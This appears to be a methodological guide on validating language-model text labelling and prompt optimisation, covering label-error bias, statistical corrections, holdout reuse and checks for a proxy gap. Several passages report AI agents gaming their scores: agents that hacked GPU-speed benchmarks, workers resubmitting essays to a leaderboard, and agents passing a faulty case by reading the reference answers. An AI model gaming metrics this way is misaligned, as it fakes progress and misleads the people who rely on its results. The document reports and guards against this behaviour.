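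The researchers then tested three agents from this lineage on a different task, speeding up small programs for graphics chips. Each agent optimised a program's speed in isolation, and the researchers checked how much of the gain remained when the program ran in a real training job. By this measure, the first agent hacked in 55% of 38 cases, a middle one in 39% and the last in 32%. A version of the agent that human engineers had developed over two years also hacked in 39%.

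Selection on private scores may have favoured agents whose gains were real, but Srikanth and colleagues don't identify the cause. The last agent's prompts also included a reminder that unseen data would decide the score, which could explain some of the change. The drop is about nine cases in a single lineage, and the researchers work for Weco AI, which developed the system.

### Why some runs transferred

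The choice of model doesn't explain the difference between Arcadia's essay run and Anthropic's results. Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in Anthropic's study and in the repeat of the essay task, where the workers again resubmitted the same text. In Anthropic's study, only 26 of 1,601 methods were reruns. One likely reason is that a new attempt there took half an hour of training and needed a written method that a monitor had approved, while a worker could resubmit an essay with almost no effort.

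The evidence is strongest for the effect of the number of benchmarks, because Chen and colleagues varied it while keeping the model and most of the procedure the same. Methods transferred when they were tuned on several benchmarks but mostly didn't when tuned on one. However, the single-benchmark tests covered only two of the ten behaviours.

A separate check on each version can partly serve the same purpose. In another experiment by Li, Jin and colleagues, an agent had to create a benchmark that was difficult for other models. One version brought their score down to 47.4, the lowest so far, but an LLM reviewer rejected it as infeasible. The agent went back to an earlier version and eventually reached 43.5 with a benchmark that passed every check. A loop guided only by the score would have built on the faulty version.

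Hiding the test data and starting each session afresh also appear in the more successful studies, but always alongside other changes. Hiding the data wasn't enough on its own, since Arcadia's workers still gamed the score. They saw the result of every submission, whereas the research agents in Srikanth and colleagues' study never saw the private scores used to decide which of them survived.

Arcadia's backdoor run is an exception to this pattern. It had the same kind of leaderboard as the essay run and no extra safeguards, yet it produced Arcadia's best work. Its workers could measure real progress themselves, which the essay writers couldn't easily do. The task may therefore matter as much as the design of the loop.

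## Testing the conclusions drawn from the pipeline's labels

Researchers usually label texts to compute an estimate, such as the share of people who left a job because of their health, or the difference between two groups. Labels that are right 90% of the time can still give a false answer, because a pipeline may make more errors in one group than in the other. In a test of 2,361 hypotheses, even the best of 18 models led to the wrong statistical conclusion about 31% of the time. Researchers can use a random sample of human-labelled texts to remove the bias that labelling errors cause, but the corrected estimates have wider margins of error and miss more real differences.

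### How accurate labels create a false difference

Suppose the transcript team compares 1,000 office workers with 1,000 nurses. In both groups, 20% left because of their health. The pipeline finds 90% of these people in each group, which is its sensitivity. Its specificity, the share of the other speakers that it correctly rejects, is 95% for office workers but only 85% for nurses, who often mention doctors for other reasons. The share that the pipeline reports is:

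reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

| | Office workers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Left because of their health | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, found by the pipeline | 180 | 180 |
| False alarms | 40 | 120 |
| Share reported | 22% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 86% |

Overall accuracy is 90% and kappa is 0.72, which many teams would accept. But the team would report that nurses are 8 percentage points more likely to leave because of their health, when there is no difference. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the false gap is about four standard errors wide, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Labelling more transcripts makes the problem worse, because with 10,000 people in each group the gap would still be 8 points but would be 13 standard errors wide.

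Errors that are equally common in both groups do less damage. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in each, then:

reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With both at 90%, a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 8, and a difference of zero stays zero. Unequal errors can create a difference or reverse one. If only 15% of the nurses had left because of their health, the pipeline would report 26%, and the team would conclude that nurses were more likely than office workers to leave for this reason when they were actually less likely.

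*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for management researchers, states that even 95% accuracy can bias an estimate arbitrarily if the errors depend on the variables under study. For a difference between two equally large groups, though, the bias at that accuracy can't exceed 10 percentage points. It reaches 10 only if every error in one group is a false alarm and every error in the other is a miss. But many of the differences that social scientists study are smaller than that.

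Checking a small sample of labels in each group doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. If coders labelled 100 random transcripts from each group, they would find a statistically significant difference in specificity only about 57% of the time. Always correcting the estimate is therefore safer than correcting it only when a test finds unequal errors.

### Errors that follow respondents' traits

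*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found this pattern in real interviews. The data were 2,407 transcripts in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of them, marking each answer for themes such as religious aspirations or low educational ambition. The researchers gave the same task to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and to two versions of Llama 2. They also trained small, conventional classifiers on the sociologists' codes.

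ChatGPT agreed with the sociologists on 90.9% of labels, and the small classifiers agreed with them on 96.9%. Most themes were rare, so these figures make both look more accurate than they were. ChatGPT applied some themes far too often. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, but ChatGPT found them about three times as often.

The researchers then tested whether each model's errors were related to the respondents' traits, including refugee status, sex, education and income. They found evidence of a relationship for one of 19 themes with the small classifiers, about what chance would produce at the 5% level. With the language models, they found strong evidence for many themes.

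The choice of codes changed the conclusions. With the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts, and the sex of the eldest child made no significant difference. With ChatGPT's codes, the regression missed the difference between refugees and hosts and wrongly indicated that parents whose eldest child was a boy were significantly more likely to have low ambitions.

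The models are very old, and the researchers used machine translations into English. Transcribers had first translated the Rohingya interviews into Bengali, which may have made errors more common for refugees. The study is still a useful warning for the transcript team, because translation, dialect and unfamiliar topics often differ between the groups that researchers want to compare.

### How often the conclusion changes

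*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. The paper uses "hacking" to mean that a researcher's choice of model or prompt produces a wrong conclusion, whether by accident or on purpose.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels. The researchers then split the texts into pairs of groups, either by known facts such as the author's party or by whether a text contained a certain keyword. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each predicting that a label is more common in one group than in the other. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model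 labels, using logistic regression and the usual 5% significance level.

A model's conclusion could be wrong in three ways. It could find a difference where the human labels showed none, miss a difference that they showed, or find one in the opposite direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference:

risk = (false positive rate + missed rate + reversed rate) / 2

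| Labels from | False positives | Missed | Reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4o, the best of the 18, was wrong on 26% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference and 36% of those where there was one. Larger models did better, but going from 1 to 8 billion parameters cut the Llama models' risk by almost 14 percentage points, while going from 8 to 70 billion cut it by only 5. Even when a model correctly found a difference and its direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

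#### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues also looked for features that predict these errors. Their statistical model explained only 15.4% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. Whether there was a significant difference to find accounted for 57% of that explained variation, the task for 21%, labelling performance (F1) for about 8%, and prompt style for under 1%. Labelling performance therefore accounted for only about 1% of all the variation.

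Performance still matters despite these shares. The analysis separated out the effects of task and model, which also affect performance, and a better prompt may help mainly by raising F1. When F1 fell below 0.5, the risk typically exceeded 40%. But on one task, a configuration with an F1 of 0.93 still had a 50% risk. Agreement among the human annotators didn't predict the risk.

Conclusions were least reliable near the significance threshold, where error rates approached 70%. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a few changed labels can move a p-value from 0.04 to 0.06. But wrong conclusions were also common far from the threshold, which would happen if the models' labeling errors differed between the two groups.

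A researcher who chooses the pipeline after seeing the result can usually get the answer they want. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of those with a difference, at least one combination reversed it. High figures are unsurprising with at least 90 combinations per hypothesis, but the seven best models alone could still produce a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a difference. A team can make the same selection without intending to deceive, by adjusting its prompt until the regression looks sensible.

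#### How far the results apply

The study treats human labels as error-free, but the relabelling of 14 political science studies gives reason to doubt that assumption. The researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but many tasks had only one annotator per text. A non-significant result with human labels also doesn't prove there is no difference, so some of the results counted as false positives may be real effects. The estimates changed little in the researchers' robustness checks.

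Just over half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a keyword. A model's errors may well depend on the words in a text, so the risk could be lower in studies that compare groups such as men and women.

The models are a bigger limitation because they come from the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 and 3 families, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have rerun the 2,361 tests on current models, so the 31% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

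The closest follow-up, *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026), applied some newer models to two published studies. One was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils. Human graders had scored the pupils' essays, and the programme raised the scores for social studies essays by an effect size of 0.44. When eight language models graded the essays instead, each model's scores showed a significant benefit, but the estimated effect sizes ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human graders' scores, at 0.73, didn't give the estimate closest to the human-graded result.

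Random grading errors could explain part of the shortfall. If a model's scores correlate at 0.7 with the human scores and its errors are unrelated to the programme, an effect of 0.44 shrinks to about 0.31. The lowest estimates probably also have another cause, such as the model giving too little credit for what the programme taught.

The second study was about how Russian state television reports economic news. The original researchers had found that it tends to credit officials with good news. Labels from some models reproduced this finding, while labels from others suggested that it tends to blame officials for bad news. The choice of model therefore changed the conclusion, not just the size of an effect.

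Yang and Wang also simulated a drug trial to separate accuracy from bias. The drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and purely random errors estimated it at 0.62. Two other annotators were about 94% accurate, but their misses were concentrated in one arm of the trial, and their estimates of 0.37 and 1.43 were farther from the true effect.

### Opposite errors that cancel out

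Different models can also make opposite errors on the same task. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, audited three small open models on six tasks that involved labelling tweets, with four prompts each. Human annotators had marked 43% of the tweets in one task as hate speech:

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged | Share reported as hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
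| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

A team that switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a study would report a large rise in hate speech even if the actual rate had stayed the same. On a related task, Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of non-offensive ones.

Zephyr's estimate of 43.0% is exactly right only because the roughly 68 hateful tweets it missed were offset by roughly 68 others that it wrongly flagged. Whether the errors cancel depends on how common hate speech is. With the same error rates, Zephyr's estimate would be 33% in a community where the true share was 20%, and 51% in one where it was 60%. A team that had checked only the overall share would trust the model and then underestimate the difference between the communities by more than half.

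All three models underestimated the share of tweets about abortion that opposed it. Human annotators put the share at 67.5%, while the models' estimates ranged from 27.9% to 43.9% with a neutral prompt. Asking Mistral to reason first raised its estimate from 43.9% to 53.9%, and asking it to be safe and fair lowered it to 37.1%. No prompt fixed the errors across models.

Kotte attributes these patterns to the models' training to be agreeable and harmless, but the three models differ in too many ways for a comparison to establish the cause. The models are also small and dated, and the abortion task had only 280 tweets. Still, misses and false alarms can cancel each other out with any model, so a team should look at them separately.

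### Correcting an estimate with audited texts

Statisticians have developed several methods that combine many cheap model labels with a few human ones, but researchers have been slow to use them. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, but only a handful mentioned that it could undermine later statistical conclusions. More recent guidance, including *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, covers the problem.

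#### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human labels to measure the pipeline's average error and then subtract it. For a share, the formula is:

corrected share = pipeline's share in the large sample − (pipeline's share in the audit − coders' share in the audit)

The transcript team draws another 100 office workers and 100 nurses at random, separate from the 1,000 in each group. Coders label these 200 transcripts without seeing the pipeline's labels. If the audit turns out exactly as expected, the pipeline marks 30 of the 100 nurses as "health" and the coders mark 20, so the team subtracts 10 points from 30% and gets 20%. Among the office workers, the pipeline marks 22 and the coders mark 20, so 22% also becomes 20%, which removes the false difference between the groups.

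A real audit would vary by chance, and the standard error has to reflect this. For each group:

variance = Var(pipeline's label − coders' label) / 100 + Var(pipeline's label) / 1,000

This gives 0.0596/100 + 0.1716/1,000 = 0.00077 for office workers and 0.13/100 + 0.21/1,000 = 0.00151 for nurses. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, or about 0.048. With only the 200 human labels, the standard error would be 0.057, so the pipeline's labels make the estimate only modestly more precise.

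The audited transcripts can't come from the tuning set, because overfitting would make the correction too small.

Nearly all the gain in precision comes from the office workers, for whom the pipeline is more accurate. If its specificity for nurses were 80% instead of 85%, the corrected estimate for nurses would be less precise than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the pipeline's labels a weight, λ, between 0 (ignoring them) and 1 (using them fully). In the example, the best weights are about 0.72 for office workers and 0.52 for nurses, and they reduce the standard error to about 0.040. Without the pipeline, the team would need 200 human labels per group to match that standard error.

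#### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) builds the correction into each text's label, so the corrected labels are easy to use in a regression with many variables. In one of the paper's simulations, 95% confidence intervals based on uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy contained the true value only 40% of the time.

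Their method first predicts the coders' label for every text from the pipeline's label and other known facts. It then computes a pseudo-label:

pseudo-label = prediction + (R / π) × (coders' label − prediction)

R is 1 if coders audited the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability of an audit. Suppose the team audits one transcript in ten, so π is 0.1, and the prediction for a nurse is 1 when the coders' label would be 0. The pseudo-label is 1 if nobody audits the transcript and 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9 if someone does. Although −9 isn't a possible label for a person, the expected pseudo-label is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which is the coders' label.

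The method works however biased the pipeline is, as long as the team knows each transcript's probability of being audited and none of these probabilities is zero. The team could audit nurses' transcripts more often than office workers', but it couldn't audit only the transcripts that looked suspicious. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets and found that its estimates had low bias and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

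#### Confidence-driven inference

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, choose the texts for human labelling more efficiently. They ask the language model for a label and then for the probability that the label is correct. As human labels come in, a second model learns to predict the squared error of the first model's labels from its stated confidence. Each text's chance of being labelled by a human is proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, so a text with a predicted squared error of 0.36 is three times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.04.

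The final estimate accounts for these unequal chances and weights the model's labels in a way similar to *PPI++*. On tasks about politeness, stance and media bias, the method needed over 25% fewer human labels for the same precision.

In large samples, the weight protects against bad model labels, but it can't correct for a poor choice of texts to code. If a model is most confident where it is most often wrong, coders will check too few of the transcripts it mislabels. The estimate will still be unbiased, but it may be less precise than one from a simple random sample.

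All three methods correct toward the coders' labels, so they keep any errors the coders make.

### False positives and missed effects

Correction reduces false positives at the cost of missing more real differences. In the transcript example, the chances are roughly:

| Labels used | Standard error | False positive if there is no difference | Detects a real difference of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
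| Pipeline only | 2.0 points | 98% | Over 99% |
| 100 human labels per group | 5.7 points | 5% | 38% |
| Plain correction | 4.8 points | 5% | 55% |
| Weighted correction | 4.0 points | 5% | 66% |

The last column shows the case where 20% of office workers and 30% of nurses left because of their health. The pipeline alone almost always detects this difference, but it would almost always report a difference even if there were none, so the team can learn very little from its result.

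Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in their data. With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was around 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for all the other texts raised it to 30% or more. Confidence-driven inference brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.

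They also found that 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used model labels. This seems to contradict the worked example, in which the pipeline's labels helped. The small size of some datasets may be one reason. The human sample could make up as much as 70% of a dataset, so in some cases 1,000 human labels covered most of the texts and model labels could add little. The researchers also drew the sample from the full set of human labels they used to judge each method, so by their standard it contained no labelling errors. A team with 10,000 transcripts and money for 200 human labels may gain more from a correction.

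Which error matters more depends on the study. A team that wants to announce a new finding should use corrected estimates or human labels alone. A team looking for leads to investigate by other means might accept more false positives, but it should say so and shouldn't present the uncorrected p-values as evidence.

### Bounds for ambiguous texts

The corrections assume that every text has one right label. Nakamura and colleagues instead propose computing the estimate twice when a codebook allows coders to label some texts either way, choosing those labels to make the estimate first as low and then as high as possible. If 18% of the nurses clearly left because of their health and another 5% are ambiguous, the share lies between 18% and 23%. If the figures for office workers are the same, the difference between the groups could lie between −5 and +5 percentage points.

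The team uses disagreement among several models as a rough sign of ambiguity so that people don't have to review every text. It then corrects this measure by having people review a random sample, much as design-based supervised learning corrects labels. Reviewers should mark a text as ambiguous when in doubt, because missing an ambiguous text can make the bounds too narrow, while marking a clear one as ambiguous only widens them.

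Nakamura and colleagues tried this on a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They reviewed 200 of the study's 4,525 speech segments and judged 24 ambiguous. In one, the speaker called climate change a grave threat to humankind's survival but didn't mention the Security Council, which the study's definition also required. The bounds were wide enough that different defensible labels could reverse the sign of an estimated coefficient. Design-based supervised learning gave much narrower intervals because it assigned every segment a single correct label.

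*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses bounds for a different problem, in which the texts have right answers but the team knows the pipeline's error rates only roughly. Suppose the pipeline reports 30% for nurses, and the team is confident that its sensitivity is between 85% and 95% and its specificity between 82% and 88%. The true share then lies between about 16% and 25%.

Bounds can be too wide. In the transcript example, the difference reaches 5 points only if every ambiguous case from a nurse counts as "health" and every ambiguous case from an office worker counts as "not health". A team would normally apply one reading of the codebook to both groups, and if the ambiguous cases were of the same kind, the difference would stay close to zero. The team can also report the estimate under each consistent reading, to show whether the conclusion changes under a plausible reading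 or only under an extreme combination of labels.

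## Designing checks that reveal the gap

No single check shows how much of a rising score is real. Fresh cases expose overfitting, while the proxy gap shows up only on a measure that doesn't share the proxy's faults, such as expert review. Expert time is expensive, so the transcript team should run the cheap checks first:

| Step | Check | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical checks and canary cases | Broken outputs, leaked answers | Exploits that leave the output well formed, such as stock phrases |
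| 2 | Fresh cases, same proxy score | The overfitting gap | The proxy gap |
| 3 | Cases newer than the model | Gains from remembered texts or outcomes | Faults in the score itself |
| 4 | Changed inputs | Labels that depend on irrelevant features | Features nobody tests, and the size of the gap |
| 5 | Blind expert comparison | The proxy gap | Errors that experts share with the proxy |
| 6 | Random audit of the final labels | Bias in the conclusions | Errors made by the auditing coders |

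If an agent does the tuning, check-ins can also help the team decide which parts of the agent's log to read.

### Mechanical checks and canary cases

PROCTOR, the prompt optimiser that Wahi built for contract review and code ratings, is a practical model for the first step. Before an LLM reviewer reads a proposed change, a program rejects it if any of these is true:

- The change adds more than one example to the prompt.
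- It edits more than two instructions, or more than five when the prompt needs restructuring.
- It tells the pipeline to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services.
- The changed prompt no longer parses, or its declared output format is different.

The limits on examples and edits make it harder to memorise the tuning cases. The ban on file access removes one way to get the answers, and the format check is meant to catch changes that would stop the scoring script from reading correct findings. Running these checks before testing the pipeline also saves money. In one run, the models that diagnosed, drafted and reviewed a change used about 15,000 tokens, while testing the pipeline used about 45 million.

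PROCTOR then follows two rules:

apply a change only if it passes the mechanical checks and the reviewer approves it

keep it only if R(changed prompt) ≥ R(old prompt)

R is the pass rate on the tuning set. Because the second rule accepts ties, a prompt can drift without any evidence of improvement. R also depends on the same labels and judges that the optimiser may be exploiting. Wahi wants mechanical rules to determine the final result, but in the suites with free-form output an LLM judge still decides which cases pass, and so which changes are kept.

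To watch for overfitting, PROCTOR splits each suite into tuning and held-out sets once, before tuning starts, with the same ratio of passes to failures in each. The models that write and review changes never receive held-out cases. The coordinating agent reads only the overall held-out pass rate. If the tuning rate rises while the held-out rate doesn't, it records a warning but doesn't block the change. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set.

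A canary case is one that no honest analysis can pass, so a pass signals a leak or a fault. Wahi got the idea from the faulty contract case, whose reference answer called the full stop in a standard preamble a fatal violation. Agents passed that case by reading the answers.

One canary is enough when the reference answer is a strange sentence, but a yes-or-no answer needs several because a pipeline could match one by mistake. The transcript team could take ten transcripts with an obvious label and reverse the label in the reference file. A pipeline that mislabels 5% of such transcripts would match four or more of the reversed labels only about once in 1,000 tests, so four matches would justify an investigation. The team should leave these transcripts out of the score and out of the failures it shows the optimiser, so that the pipeline isn't tuned to match the wrong labels.

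A canary can't reveal overfitting or a preamble that inflates the judge's score, and a selective exploit could avoid detection by failing it. Wahi also lists faults that widen the proxy gap but that no mechanical rule in PROCTOR catches, including judges that rank a trivial error above a serious one and judges that fail correct reasoning because of its wording. Wahi has only a partial remedy for lenient judges and hasn't measured its effect.

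### How many fresh cases a team needs

The standard error of an accuracy score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of cases. At 80% accuracy, it is about 9 percentage points with 19 cases, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400.

PROCTOR's best evidence of real improvement comes from a suite of 100 cases, 81 used for tuning and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and by 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is a net gain of only two cases out of 19, and a rerun alone can shift the result by one case. If the new prompt had changed the outcome of four held-out cases, with each change equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the chance of a net gain of at least two would be 31%. Both sets were also scored in the same way, so some of the gain may be in the proxy score and not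 in analytical quality.

When two versions label the same cases, the team should count the cases on which they differ. On the transcript team's 300 held-out transcripts, agreement with the coders rose from 74% to 80%. Suppose the tuned version gained 38 matches and lost 20. The standard error of the 6-point gain is then:

√(38 + 20 − 18² / 300) / 300 = 2.5 points

Treating the two scores as independent would give 3.4 points. Even with the paired calculation, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so 300 transcripts are enough to show that the score improved but not by how much.

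### Why repeated use wears out a held-out set

Each time a team changes the pipeline after seeing a held-out score, some information about those particular cases enters the design. After enough of these changes, the held-out set becomes a second tuning set.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that a held-out set can fail to expose an inflated score if the analyst has used that set to choose a classifier's attributes. In its experiment, 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases each had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. An analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data.

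Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. For each version, the program compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out. The number of versions it can score grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them overfit.

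In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, but its formal guarantee requires far more held-out data than most teams have. To keep 100 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires over five million held-out cases, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment.

#### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a method for reporting scores in machine-learning competitions where entrants submit many versions and see their results on a public leaderboard. The method releases a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so entrants can't exploit small fluctuations in the score.

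With k submissions and n cases, the worst-case errors grow roughly as:

ordinary leaderboard: √(k / n)

Ladder: (log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

In the attack behind the first formula, someone submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each case. With 100 random submissions, the vote would match about 63% of the transcript team's 300 held-out labels, and with 300 submissions it would match about 71%. It would still be right only half the time on new transcripts. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed small.

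Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder in honest use, applying it to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and got nearly the same rankings as the ordinary leaderboard. Their practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. For the transcript team, that would be about 2.5 points, so a prompt that gained one point on the held-out set would get no new score.

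*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents developed models for eight tasks and were told only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. On unseen data, they did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw exact scores. This one-bit feedback is therefore a sensible default for a team that has to consult a held-out set repeatedly.

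The ordinary agents in the same study also hardly overfitted in up to several hundred attempts. But their validation sets, which served the same purpose as a tuning set, contained at least 5,000 cases. For 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the study's general formula guarantees one-bit results to within 2.4 to 4.7 points with 5,000 cases, but only to within 10 to 19 points with 300. A team with a small held-out set should save it for a few major decisions and label new cases when it needs more.

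Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect overfitting without further labels. They summarised an agent's strategy in a short prompt and had a fresh agent rebuild the model from the summary and the training data. They tested this on agents that could read the validation cases and had been told to maximise the score at all costs. Of 102 checkpoints, 38 overfitted by more than 10%. Models rebuilt from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the original score for each of those 38, but for only 6 of the other 64. A transcript team could try this with a long tuned prompt. It would miss most proxy gaps, however, because the instructions that cause them, such as beginning every explanation with a stock phrase, fit easily into a short summary.

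### Testing on cases newer than the model

Even if the optimiser never used a case, the language model's training text may have included it or a report of its outcome. The pipeline may then score well through memorisation. A held-out set from the same period won't reveal this, because the training text may include those cases too. The team can instead test on cases from after the model's training cutoff.

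Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, used the cutoff to examine a subtle form of leakage. They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of calls in which large American companies discussed their earnings, and asked it to rate each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. A second prompt was identical except for one sentence, which disclosed that the rating would help predict the company's stock return. The researchers then calculated how much more the fifth of companies with the highest ratings earned each month than the fifth with the lowest:

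| Period | Goal not disclosed | Goal disclosed | Advantage of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model's cutoff | 1.069% | 1.552% | 0.483 points |
| After the cutoff | 2.239% | 2.269% | 0.030 points |

Both ratings still predicted returns after the cutoff, but disclosing the goal no longer gave an advantage. Cao and colleagues infer that disclosing the goal had led the model to shift its ratings towards patterns it had learned from actual returns before the cutoff. They found the same result when the model rated competitive pressure to predict company earnings.

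Comparing the prompts is essential. Returns followed the ratings more closely in the later period, so a team that had tested only the goal-disclosed prompt would have seen its predictive power rise after the cutoff, from 1.552% to 2.269%, and found nothing wrong. The transcript team should likewise run both the first and the tuned version on old and new interviews, and check whether the tuned version's lead shrinks on the new ones.

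The evidence is fairly weak. The period after the cutoff covers only 15 months, the change in the advantage was barely significant in the main regression (p = 0.046), and GPT-4o-mini is an old model. But the precaution takes almost no effort, because a prompt for labelling transcripts doesn't need to mention that the team expects nurses to leave because of their health more often than office workers do.

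### Changing the inputs

A changed-input test edits a text and checks whether the edit affects the label as it should. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) catalogues many such edits. For example, adding irrelevant sentences should not change the answer, while swapping "before" and "after" should.

A good test set includes some edits that should change the label and some that should not. Otherwise, a pipeline could pass every test by switching its answer after any edit, or by always answering "no". *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses both kinds of edit to test LLM judges. Rewriting an answer so that it clearly violates the rubric should reverse the verdict, but adding blank lines or paraphrasing should not.

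The transcript team could make these edits:

| Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Add a routine visit to the doctor to the transcript of someone who left for better pay | Label stays "not health" |
| Change the speaker's job from nurse to office worker | Label stays the same |
| Delete every statement that health was a reason for leaving, but keep the mentions of a doctor | Label changes from "health" to "not health" |

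Two people should agree on the expected label before the pipeline runs, because the effect of an edit can be unclear. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* handles this uncertainty by having an annotator rate how far each edit shifts support towards another answer.

 In this 2026 paper, only an edit that strongly supports another answer should change the model's answer.

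These tests usually depend on someone suspecting a particular feature. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) reduces that dependence by estimating which word most influenced the model's answer. It then removes or weakens that word while keeping the meaning of the text. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on a shortcut.

A team can also edit the codebook to check whether a model applies its rules consistently. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on classifying what one political actor did to another in news reports. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases to the category names raised the average F1 score across 15 categories from 0.457 to 0.633. But in a test on 312 reports, reversing the order of the entries in this fuller codebook changed 21.2%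 of the labels, although the rules were the same. The higher F1 score therefore doesn't show that the models applied the rules consistently, though their labels may still be more accurate on average. The models are old, so a team should run this test on its own model. This is easy because, as Halterman and Keith point out, the test needs no reference labels.

The edits have to be complete. He and colleagues also attached category names to different definitions, but some of their instructions still used the original names, so they couldn't tell how much of the models' poor performance came from relying on the names' familiar meanings. The team should also run some unedited transcripts twice to find out how often labels change without any edit.

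Changed-input tests examine what a label is based on, as does grain calibration, which splits a concept into separate questions. The tests can show that a pipeline relies on mentions of doctors, but not how many of the 10,000 labels are wrong as a result.

### Comparing two versions blind

To measure the proxy gap, experts compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. For each transcript, they see both outputs in random order, without the coders' labels, and choose the better one or record that they can't decide. The team first removes differences in layout and any stock phrases, because experts may also favour a polished answer.

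If the two versions are equally good, each should win about half of the decided pairs. The number of decided pairs needed to detect a true win rate of w, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]²

Detecting a 60% win rate takes 194 pairs, while a 70% win rate takes only 47 and a 55% win rate takes 783. The team should fix the number of pairs in advance, because stopping as soon as the new version is ahead would favour it.

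The experts only need to read transcripts on which the two outputs differ. If the versions give different labels on 15% of transcripts, the team would have to run both on about 1,300 transcripts to find 194 differences. The coders labelled only 600, but the comparison doesn't require reference labels, so the team can also use the other 9,400.

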